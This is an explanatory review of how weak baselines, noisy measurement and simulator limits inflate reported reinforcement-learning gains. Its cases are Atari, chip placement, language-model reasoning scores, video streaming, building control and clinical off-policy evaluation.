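In 2019, an algorithm called SimPLe seemed to learn Atari games from far less experience than Rainbow. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score on more than half of the 26 games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. A few months later, in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) changed some of Rainbow's settings, and Rainbow overtook SimPLe. Much of SimPLe's reported gain had therefore come from a low score for Rainbow.

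SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, then practises with PPO inside the predicted game. In this way it turned about 100,000 real steps into 15.2 million simulated ones. Its designers had tuned Rainbow too, but for runs of a million steps, ten times as long as the benchmark allows. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted it to short runs with three changes:

- Rainbow updated its network after every step instead of every fourth.
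- It added up 20 steps of rewards, instead of 3, before relying on its own estimate of the rest.
- It started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, which is a fifth of the whole budget.

With five seeds per game, this version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. "Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari", which introduced SimPLe, notes that this comparison used scores from its first preprint, which were later improved. Against the improved scores, each algorithm wins 13 games.

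Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, argued that SimPLe's advantage came from extra training updates rather than from its predictions of the game. Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four steps, and SimPLe's simulated practice multiplies that rate by about 126. When Kielak let Rainbow make eight updates per step, Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games. Rainbow finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Extra updates may not be the whole explanation, since van Hasselt and colleagues did about as well with one update per step. Later studies call Kielak's version of Rainbow OTR and van Hasselt's DER.

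Kielak found a similar pattern with another algorithm, Episodic Backward Update. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it won only 14 once DQN updated at every step.

More training runs would only have measured the gap between SimPLe and a poorly adapted Rainbow more precisely. A baseline can be weak because researchers tuned it less, gave it less computation, used an old version, or chose a measure that suits the new method. This can happen without bad intent. Designers look for a bug when their new method scores badly, but they have less reason to look when the baseline does.

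### The chip layout dispute

A computer chip contains macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and up to millions of small logic cells. The placement of the macros affects the chip's wire length, power use and speed. In June 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could take under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The team also reported better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic layout program.

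Simulated annealing starts from a layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that helps and some that do not, accepting fewer harmful ones as the search goes on. The technique dates from the 1980s, and its results depend heavily on the choice of moves and the number of attempts.

Google's agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional program then positions clusters of logic cells, and the agent receives a penalty called the proxy cost. This is a weighted sum of estimated wire length, density and congestion. The proxy cost is much quicker to compute than the final wire length, power and timing, which engineers learn only after a commercial program has routed the wires.

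The most extensive outside test of the method is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). The team presented a first assessment at a conference in 2023, and a journal accepted the much larger update in December 2025. Between the two, three of the *Nature* paper's authors replied to the first assessment: Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, argued that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method as published. They had four main objections:

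- The agent had no pre-training. Google's agent first practised on 20 other chip blocks. On an open processor design called Ariane, an agent without this practice took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.
- It had too little computation, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- Training stopped before the agent had converged, meaning before its results had levelled off.
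- The test chips used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks used 7 nanometres or less. Newer technology creates different problems, such as congestion at lower densities.

For the update, Cheng and colleagues used AlphaChip, the current version of Google's released code, with the pre-trained network that Google published in August 2024. They raised the number of programs collecting training data to 256 and doubled training from 200 to 400 iterations. If a run failed to converge, they repeated it at least twice before reporting a failure. They also added 7-nanometre designs.

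They also strengthened the annealing baseline. It now runs 80 searches in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. This lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with their earlier version, while using a quarter of the processors.

The table shows results after routing for three designs in an open 7-nanometre technology. Lateness (total negative slack) is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines. Lower is better for both measures.

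| Design and measure | AlphaChip | Annealing | Human | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, wire (m) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Ariane, lateness (ns) | 105 | 141 | 82 | 146 |
| BlackParrot, wire (m) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.52 | 6.10 |
| BlackParrot, lateness (ns) | 1,449 | 425 | 357 | 240 |
| MemPool, wire (m) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| MemPool, lateness (ns) | 629 | 941 | 193 | 225 |

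Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had less lateness in five according to the published table, or six according to the text. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on five of the six larger cases. Annealing also used much less computation. On one version of BlackParrot, it used 896 processor-hours, compared with about 21,500 for AlphaChip if one GPU counts as ten processors.

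These results support ranking annealing and human layouts ahead of AlphaChip overall, but annealing's lead depends on the measure. A designer who cared mainly about timing could reasonably prefer AlphaChip to annealing on some of these chips, though a human layout was usually better still.

### What the update settles

The update answers the objection about pre-training most directly. With Google's own pre-trained network, AlphaChip still had a higher proxy cost and longer wires than annealing in most cases. Pre-training did help on one large design, made of four copies of Ariane, where the pre-trained agent converged and training from scratch failed. On single copies of Ariane, an agent trained from scratch converged about as fast as a pre-trained one, which contradicts the large speed-up Google reported.

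The longer training and repeated attempts make it unlikely that the runs simply ended before the agent could converge. The instability is still a finding, since two runs with the same seed on the same machine could differ in whether they converged.

Cheng and colleagues answer the objection about computation partly by argument. They still used 8 GPUs rather than 16, and 256 collecting programs rather than 512, but they cite a later paper by Google researchers that recommends an 8-GPU setup and describes extra collectors as a way to save time. A direct check on Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane also supports them, because their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 that Google had published. Annealing reached 0.750, with wires estimated to be about 14% shorter.

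The objection about chip technology has been only partly answered. Google's public design lacks the information needed for full routing, so the comparison on it relies on estimates. The other 7-nanometre designs use an academic technology kit rather than a factory's real process. No public test has yet measured final power and timing on a commercial chip of the generation Google designs for.

On at least one design, annealing's lead on the proxy cost is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, annealing averaged 0.926 over ten seeds and an agent trained from scratch averaged 0.949 over nine runs, both with a standard deviation of 0.010. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat runs of the pre-trained agent in the same way.

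### What the two sides still dispute

Each side accuses the other of withholding what a replication needs. Goldie and colleagues say that all their code is open except two functions supplied as compiled programs, and that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before its release. Cheng and colleagues reply that neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025, and that they know of no published replication by outsiders. Most of the original test blocks were parts of Google's own processors, which remain secret.

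Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the first assessment's 45-nanometre results and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their code, scripts and data, and others have reproduced their annealing results. Their 12-nanometre figures are still in relative units because the manufacturer's technology is confidential.

They also disagree about which baselines were fair in 2021. Goldie and colleagues call RePlAce the state of the art at the time and say they consulted one of its creators about its settings. Cheng and colleagues reply that the *Nature* team used a version that its developers had retired in January 2021, five months before publication. Goldie and colleagues also object to the commercial program, which they describe as closed software released years after their method. But Cheng and colleagues found that the program's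 2019 version also produced shorter wires on Ariane than AlphaChip did, 0.88 metres against 1.01.

The two groups also disagree about the proxy cost. Across 30 good layouts from the learned method, its rank correlation was 0.40 with the final wire length but below 0.1 with the two timing measures. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agent is optimising the wrong target. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this analysis that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that looking only at good layouts leaves out most of the range. Both points can be true, but a designer choosing between good layouts is working in the range where the proxy cost barely correlates with timing.

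Google's strongest evidence comes from inside the company. In a blind study of 20 blocks in 2020, engineers preferred the agent's layout to one commercial program's in 13 cases and the program's in 4, with 3 ties. In the comparison with a second program, they preferred the agent's layout in 15 cases and the program's in 1, with 4 ties. Google has since used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its processors. *Nature* investigated the complaints and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding the work. Use in production shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned annealing program would have done on the same blocks.

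Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the logic cells, but Cheng and colleagues left it out of the update's main comparison because they wanted to test the original claim. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the 2021 method's general superiority, but weaker evidence about the best system Google could build today.

### Language models and their starting scores

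Researchers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually compare it with the same model before that training. In mathematics, a program checks each final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. The reported gain is the accuracy after training minus the accuracy before, so an error in measuring the starting model's accuracy changes the reported gain by the same amount.

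Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied how much scores on reasoning tests vary when the model stays the same. A common test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. A model picks its words partly at random, and the score of a single trained model could vary by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds. These seeds affect only the test, so this range doesn't include the additional variation between training runs.

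Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable words, moved them by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Scores fell when the limit on answer length cut off the reasoning, or when the prompt lacked the format used in the model's training.

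Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested many published models under one protocol, with ten seeds for the small tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with 32 attempts per question. The table compares their AIME 2024 results with those originally reported. All three trained models started from the model in the first row.

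| Model | Reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (start) | | 28.7 | |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's apparent gain of 18 points over this starting score falls to 1 or 2. DeepScaleR keeps a gain of 8 to 10, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it was the only model in this group with solid improvements across tests. They concluded that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement, which looks slightly harsh for AIME 2024, where its 6-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors based on their published standard deviations. On AIME 2025, which has new questions, it gained only 1.7 points, well within the noise.

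Standardised scores are sometimes higher than reported ones. Tu and colleagues measured one NVIDIA model 9 points below its reported score on one test and 6 points above it on another. Their comparison shows that reported scores are unreliable, but it covers only models after training. Finding out how much each gain shrinks also requires measuring the starting model again under the same protocol.

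In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely shared papers gave for their models before training. Most of the papers gave scores well below the official figure or the one that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when tested properly. Likely causes include wrong prompt formats, unsuitable temperatures, short answer limits and programs that failed to recognise correct answers. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cope with all of these problems, and the paper then reports an improvement in formatting as one in reasoning.

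One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised a model's score on a set of 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. If the starting score was too low, both gains are too large, but the 7.4-point difference between them is unaffected. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their own check is weakened because some official figures come from prompts that include worked examples, which the trained models may not have had.

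The choice of baseline model can turn a gain into a loss. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.3% of the same 500 problems, and a reinforcement learning method called Oat-Zero raised this by about 15 points to 79.4%. But the model developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, 3.5 points higher than Oat-Zero. Researchers studying what training adds to a raw model need the comparison with the base version, while people choosing a model to use need the comparison with the instruction-tuned one.

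Reinforcement learning did beat the stronger baseline in one case. Open Reasoner Zero outscored the instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of six tests, including AIME 2025, where it scored 15.7% against 7.3%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly have only 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds to the leading models of late 2026. Such results are still hard to interpret. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines several surprising claims, such as that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset. It connects the conflicting conclusions about these claims to how well the model already suits the task, which is a property of the baseline as much as of the training method.

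### Matched budgets and the choice of measure

A language model can also score higher when given more attempts. The measure pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, four attempts include a right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A paper that gives the trained model four attempts but the starting model only one could therefore report a large gain even if training had changed nothing.

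Tu and colleagues ask researchers to give the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts and plot accuracy against that number. They cite studies in which the starting model narrowed or closed the gap as attempts increased, which suggests that training had mostly made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. In other studies, the trained model kept an advantage that extra attempts could not easily reproduce. In either case, the curve helps users choose between the models. A user who can check answers automatically may prefer many attempts from the cheaper starting model, while a user who needs one answer benefits from training.

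A measure can favour the new method in less obvious ways. On a set of factual questions, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1% respectively. Counting only right answers would favour the second model because it guesses more, and would leave out its additional wrong answers. A model of the same size that learned from worked examples showed the same pattern, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

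Another problem is that models may have already seen the test questions. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer for 58% of an older set of 500 problems, but for none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. This suggests that the model had seen many of the older problems, although AIME problems are also harder, so an improvement on the older set may come from better recall.

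### Checks for a fair comparison

No baseline is the strongest possible, and researchers cannot tune every rival forever. A few checks would still have caught most of the problems above:

- Reproduce a known score for the baseline first. If a model's official accuracy is 80% and the team measures 60%, the team should find out why before training anything.
- Tune the baseline for the task at hand, with as many trials as the new method gets. Rainbow's designers had chosen its settings for runs 500 times as long as those in Atari 100k.
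- Include the best conventional method available, in a current version. For traffic signals this means a responsive controller with tuned timings as well as a fixed plan, and for video streaming a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored.
- Report the measure that the user cares about, such as final chip timing, alongside any proxy used in training.
- Run both methods on the same hardware and software, with enough seeds to detect the claimed gain.
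- Publish the code, the settings and the individual outputs of both methods, so that critics can test the baseline themselves.

Papers disagree on whether the models being compared should share decoding settings. Tu and colleagues want the same settings for all models, while Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each. A shared temperature can favour the models it suits, but tuning each model separately on a small test can pick settings that scored well by chance. A good compromise is to tune each model with the same effort on questions that are not in the final test, then fix the settings before running it.

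Researchers also have to decide whether to give the methods equal numbers of steps or equal computation. SimPLe and Rainbow had the same number of steps in the game but used very different amounts of computation. For an agent that must learn in a real building, a method that uses far more computation could still be the better choice, but researchers should then allow the baseline as much computation. With a fast simulator, it makes more sense to give both methods the same computing time.

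## Evidence from simulators, logged data and real use

Most of the comparisons so far used simulators. Researchers can also estimate a policy's performance from records of a system that someone else controlled, or run the policy on the real system. Each source of evidence suits some kinds of robustness better than others.

| Question | Simulator | Logged data | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other seeds and hyperparameters work? | Many runs are often affordable | Training is cheap, but the records may not match every policy it produces | Usually only one or two policies |
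| Does the policy cope with changed conditions? | Any change that researchers can model | Changes that occurred during recording | Changes that occur during the trial |
| Does the method work elsewhere? | As many instances as the simulator can generate | Sites that keep suitable records | Sites that take part |
| Main source of error | Differences between the model and reality | Few matching records, and unrecorded reasons for past decisions | Chance, and other differences between the groups |

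A simulator is the most flexible of the three sources of evidence, but its errors carry over into all the results it produces, and more runs do not reduce them.

### A randomised trial of video streaming

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several versions, from small, blurry files to large, sharp ones. The player keeps some downloaded video in a buffer. If the next chunk takes T seconds to arrive and the buffer holds B seconds of video, playback stalls for max(T − B, 0) seconds. A bitrate algorithm chooses which version of each chunk to download, balancing picture quality against the risk of a stall.

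Pensieve makes this choice with a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which replays recorded network speeds. Its designers reported improvements of 12% to 25% over earlier methods. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested it on the public with Puffer, a website that streams live television free of charge. Puffer assigned each session at random to one of five methods, and viewers did not know which one they had:

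- BBA, a simple buffer rule, sets a limit on the size of the next chunk according to how much video is in the buffer.
- MPC-HM predicts the network speed from the last five measurements and plans several chunks ahead.
- RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of MPC-HM.
- Pensieve lets its neural network decide.
- Fugu, the team's own method, uses the same kind of planner as MPC-HM, but a neural network predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive. The network learned from Puffer's own records by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

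The main experiment ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video. The table gives the final published results. Picture quality measures how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) | Average time on site (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
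| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer rule, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was worse. The 2019 preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues) had reported the same pattern from less data, adding that Pensieve did reduce stalls on slow connections but considerably lowered picture quality there. Fugu was the only method that consistently beat the buffer rule on both stalls and quality, so machine learning can help with this task. Pensieve's disappointing result applies to a policy trained entirely in simulation.

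### Why a year of video was not enough

Stalling has a heavy-tailed distribution, so extreme values are rare but common enough to greatly affect the average. Only 4% of the streams in the trial stalled.

In a hypothetical sample, 1,000 viewers each watch for 1,000 seconds. Of these, 960 see no stalls, 38 see 10 seconds of stalling each, and two with very poor connections see 660 seconds each. Stalls take up 1,700 of the million seconds watched, or 0.17%. Without one of the two viewers with very poor connections, the figure would be about 0.10%. If random assignment happens to put both in the same group, that group's algorithm will look bad.

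In the Puffer trial, each method had at least 2.5 years of video, but the 95% confidence interval for its average stalling was still between ±13% and ±21% of that average. Two methods therefore had to differ by roughly 18% to 30% for the difference to be significant. Pensieve and the buffer rule differed by about 11%, which was too little. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video per method could not establish a 20% improvement in stalling. Earlier studies had claimed smaller improvements from experiments that lasted hours or days.

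Puffer's early results show how misleading a short experiment can be. The first preprint version of *Continual learning improves Internet video streaming* covered nine days and 8,131 hours of video, less than one year in total for all the methods. It reported that Fugu stalled 5 to 13 times less than the other methods. In the final results, the other methods stalled at most 1.7 times as much as Fugu, and RobustMPC-HM stalled slightly less than Fugu. The team also corrected errors in its analysis software in the meantime, so chance may not explain the whole change.

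Viewers' time on the site is also heavy-tailed. Fugu's viewers stayed 5% to 9% longer on average, but the whole difference came from the 4% of sessions that lasted more than three hours. Yan and colleagues say they do not fully understand this effect.

A much larger company has less trouble with noise, but its results can still be unclear. Facebook tested a method similar to Pensieve on 30 million streams and measured a 1.6% increase in bitrate, but no change in stalling beyond the statistical noise.

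The noise also makes it hard to train a policy on real viewers, because reinforcement learning depends on detecting how small changes in behaviour affect the reward. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two methods whose true performance differs by 15%. That estimate looks optimistic given their confidence intervals. Puffer would need about 12 days at its usual load to collect that much video, and training requires a great many such comparisons.

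### What the simulated network left out

A simulator avoids this noise by giving every method the same recorded network conditions. To check whether simulator results hold in real use, Yan and colleagues ran the methods in an emulator, which connected a real browser to the real server through an artificial network that replayed recorded American broadband speeds. Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture in this test, but the methods ranked differently in the trial with real viewers.

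The team also trained a version of Fugu, a supervised predictor, in the emulator, and it performed far worse on the real site than every other method. Poor transfer from simulation is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does depend more heavily on simulation, because an agent that learns by trial and error needs an environment that responds to its actions, whereas a supervised predictor can learn from records alone.

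Unrepresentative training recordings explain only part of Pensieve's weak performance on Puffer, where network speeds were distributed quite differently. In January 2020 the team tested a version trained on speeds recorded on Puffer itself. Over 3.8 years of video, it did better than the original Pensieve but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu. A recording contains only the speeds at which the requested chunks arrived, and larger chunks can arrive at a different speed from smaller ones. A simulator that replays the recorded speed regardless of the agent's choices leaves out this effect.

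Pensieve's result also has explanations that have little to do with simulation. It tries to maximise bitrate, while the trial judged picture quality. The other four methods also received the measured quality of every version of each chunk. Pensieve's original evaluation mostly used a single test video, a much easier setting than live television on six channels. Yan and colleagues asked Pensieve's designers for advice and accept that it could still be useful for familiar videos on familiar networks.

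The trial provides little evidence of how much performance depends on the random seed used in training. The team trained six Pensieve models with different exploration settings, tried them informally on a few real networks and deployed the best. The main experiment therefore tested only one trained policy, though thoroughly, and a policy from another training run might have done better or worse.

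There is unusually direct evidence that Fugu's predictor withstood most of a year of ordinary change without retraining. The team normally retrained it every day, but in a separate randomised comparison with 10.7 years of video, versions from February to May 2019 did as well as the one retrained daily, even when the oldest was about 11 months out of date. The evidence all comes from one university server and viewers in one country, so it does not show whether the same predictor would work elsewhere.

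### Trials in buildings

Few learned controllers are tested in a real building (11% of the studies in Wang and Hong's survey), and long trials are rare. In another survey, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, only seven studies (14%) reported more than 12 months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than 24. Many trials therefore don't cover all the seasons of a full year.

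The review also describes a project by Silvestri and colleagues in which simulated and real tests gave very different impressions of an agent's performance. They trained a SAC agent on a simplified thermal model calibrated with measurements from the building. In simulation, the agent controlled the temperature as well as an idealised form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building, but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

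These results are consistent, because the agent was compared with a much stronger controller in simulation. They do not measure the gap between simulation and reality, which would require running the same two controllers in both settings. The real trial does show that the policy still worked after the move to a physical building, at least for one summer.

Building trials are also harder to randomise than streaming trials, since a building can normally use only one controller at a time. If the new controller runs in May and the old one in June, the weather may explain any difference between them. A team can reduce this problem by switching between controllers in a random order, for example every few days. It should exclude data from the first hours after each switch, because heat stored in the walls under the previous controller still affects the results.

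Small differences are hard to establish even in a real trial. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a field test in an occupied house where MPC saved 18.1% of energy and model-based reinforcement learning saved 20.9%. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the test does not establish which was better. In several of the simulation studies the paper reviews, MPC did better, but in one with realistic, imperfect predictions, reinforcement learning beat a linear form of MPC.

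Their own experiment suggests a reason for the disagreement. They controlled a heat pump in one simulated house with SAC, DDPG and MPC. Each method used either a soft comfort limit, which adds a weighted penalty for discomfort to the energy cost, or a hard one, which puts comfort ahead of energy. Under the soft limit, with the largest weight in their main comparison, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use. Changing the type of limit altered energy use by 7% to 33%. Researchers who give each method a different type of limit may therefore mistake the effect of the limit for the effect of the algorithm. The experiment also gave MPC exact weather forecasts, which are not available for real buildings.

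### Estimating performance from records

A hospital cannot try out a new treatment policy on patients just to evaluate it, but it has records of thousands of past patients, their treatments and their outcomes. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how the new policy would have performed. The simplest methods give more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen.

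The importance weight of patient i is

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where

- sₜ is the patient's recorded state at time t, and aₜ is the treatment they received;
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment in that state;
- b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the clinicians would choose it;
- ∏ₜ means that the ratios for all the decisions are multiplied together.

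If Gᵢ is patient i's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death, the weighted estimate of the new policy's performance is Σwᵢ Gᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Weights become extreme when a treatment involves many decisions. Suppose the new policy recommends the same treatment on each of eight days, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time each day. Only about 6% of patients (0.7⁸) received it on all eight days. Each of them gets a weight of about 17 and everyone else gets zero, so the estimate uses only about 58 patients from a database of 1,000.

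When the weights vary less neatly, the effective sample size gives a similar warning:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

In another invented case, 10 of 1,000 patients have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 500 + 495 = 995, and their squares sum to 25,000 + 247.5 = 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. The estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 39 equally weighted patients.

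Ten patients carry half of the total weight in this case. If all ten survive, along with 90% of the others, the estimated survival rate is 95%. If two of the ten die instead, it is 85%. Readers couldn't see how much the estimate depends on these ten patients if a paper reported only the number of patients in the database.

### A policy that withholds treatment

Even a large effective sample does not guarantee a sensible estimate. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, studied the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They point out that off-policy evaluation could give a very high score to an obviously bad policy, one that never treats critically ill patients.

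This can happen because clinicians almost never withhold treatment from such patients. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients never become critical, and 24 of them die. The other 200 become critical, all receive treatment, and 80 die. The real death rate is 10.4%. The new policy matches the clinicians' decisions for the first group but would leave the second untreated. Since all 200 critical patients were treated, they each have a weight of zero. The remaining 800 each have a weight of 1, so the estimated death rate is 24/800, or 3%.

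In this example, the average weight is a better warning sign than the effective sample size, which looks excellent at 800. The average weight should be close to 1 when the records cover everything the new policy might do, but it is 0.8. Researchers should also check directly whether clinicians ever chose the recommended action for similar patients. If they never did, the records contain no evidence of what would happen.

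When Nanayakkara and colleagues compared their agents with real doctors, the agents recommended vasopressors more and more often as patients approached death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time on average, and even less often in the last ten hours. The researchers note that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures. The training data did not include these decisions, so an algorithm could wrongly learn that withholding the drug caused the death.

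Unmeasured confounding occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Adding data from more patients does not remove the bias. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their policy would outperform clinicians, and they put their off-policy estimates in a supplement.

### Different splits of the same records

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports effective sample sizes next to its results. The study examined when to give diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, to hospital patients who needed extra oxygen. The team trained a policy on 29,765 hospital stays between 2015 and 2018 and evaluated it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

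The policy covers one yes-or-no decision a day and groups patients into 60 states. In 36 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference, it leaves the decision to the clinician. In 22 states, it recommends what most clinicians already do, and in the other two it recommends the opposite.

This caution makes the policy easier to evaluate. Over the whole test set, its effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the number of stays. The estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, although the confidence interval for the reduction just reached zero. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two unusual states, the estimate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. Lee and colleagues describe this as high confidence, but 2.2% of 550 is only about 12 deaths, so a few cases could change the result considerably.

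When the team removed the rule that defers to clinicians, no policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data. Logged data are therefore less informative about a policy the further it departs from current practice, though bold changes might bring the largest benefits.

The results also depended on how the team divided the development data. Researchers normally train policies on one part and use the rest to choose the hyperparameters. Lee and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' finding that the resulting policy's performance is sensitive to this division. They therefore made ten random divisions, chose the settings that did best across them, and retrained on all the development data. They also tuned the definition of the 60 states, because it too depends on the division.

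The table shows the worst estimated death rate on the test data for several versions of the procedure. Under the clinicians' own decisions, it was 6.22%.

| Divisions of the data | State definitions tried | Worst estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.46% |
| One | Several | 6.24% |
| Ten | One | 6.00% |
| Ten | Several | 5.70% |

With one division and one state definition, an unlucky choice gave a policy that appeared worse than the clinicians. But the comparison probably favors the full procedure. The worst result listed for that procedure is identical to the study's main result, which suggests that it comes from a single policy, while the other rows give the worst of several. A fairer test would repeat the full procedure with new sets of ten divisions and report the spread.

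### Simulators built from records

Some teams use logged data to build a simulator, train a policy in it, and then estimate the policy's performance in the same simulator. In *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, Li, Li and Li (2026) review this approach for pumps that support a failing heart and argue that the test is circular. The policy learns to exploit the simulator's predictions, including its errors, which are likely to be largest where the policy departs from past practice.

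Keeping some patients out of training only partly solves this. One study in the review had records of 379 patients and set aside a fifth of them to test the simulator's forecasts. But the team estimated the policy's value inside the simulator, so the held-out patients did not show whether the policy's decisions would help anyone. The reward also consisted of measurements such as blood flow and pressure, which may not reflect survival.

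Li and colleagues also warn about timestamps. A hospital may timestamp a blood test when a nurse takes the sample, although the result arrives hours later. A policy that uses the recorded time then receives the result before any doctor did, and may appear to anticipate a crisis that the staff had already recognised. To prevent this, researchers need to store when each result became available as well as when the event occurred.

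### Steps between a simulator and a full trial

The difficulty of running a real trial does not make a simulated result stronger evidence about real use. Many researchers would object that real trials are too expensive or dangerous to demand. They have good reasons not to begin with one, since few teams run a streaming site, a building trial can last a year, and a bad medical policy could kill people. Several intermediate steps can find problems with less expense and risk.

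A team can first check its simulator against known results. If the real performance of two existing controllers is on record, the simulator should at least rank them correctly. The emulator in the Puffer study would have failed this test. The team can then train the policy in one simulator and evaluate it in another with different assumptions. A large drop in performance shows that the policy depends on details of the first simulator. A good score in both is more reassuring, but the two simulators may share an omission. For example, two streaming simulators that replay recorded speeds would both miss the effect of chunk size.

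The next step is shadow operation, which Li and colleagues call silent running. The policy receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody acts on them. This can reveal missing sensor readings, late data, impossible commands and situations unlike those in training. It also shows how often the policy's recommendations differ from the current controller's actions. It cannot show whether the policy would lead to better outcomes, because the current controller still determines what happens. According to Li and colleagues, no learned policy for reducing heart-pump support has reached even this stage.

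A staged trial gives the policy control gradually. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a system that first only monitors a building, then suggests adjustments, and finally sends temperature settings to the existing controllers. The conventional equipment stays in place throughout, so engineers can return to it if something goes wrong. A cautious team might also begin with one floor or a mild season, though success there would be weak evidence that the policy can handle a heatwave.

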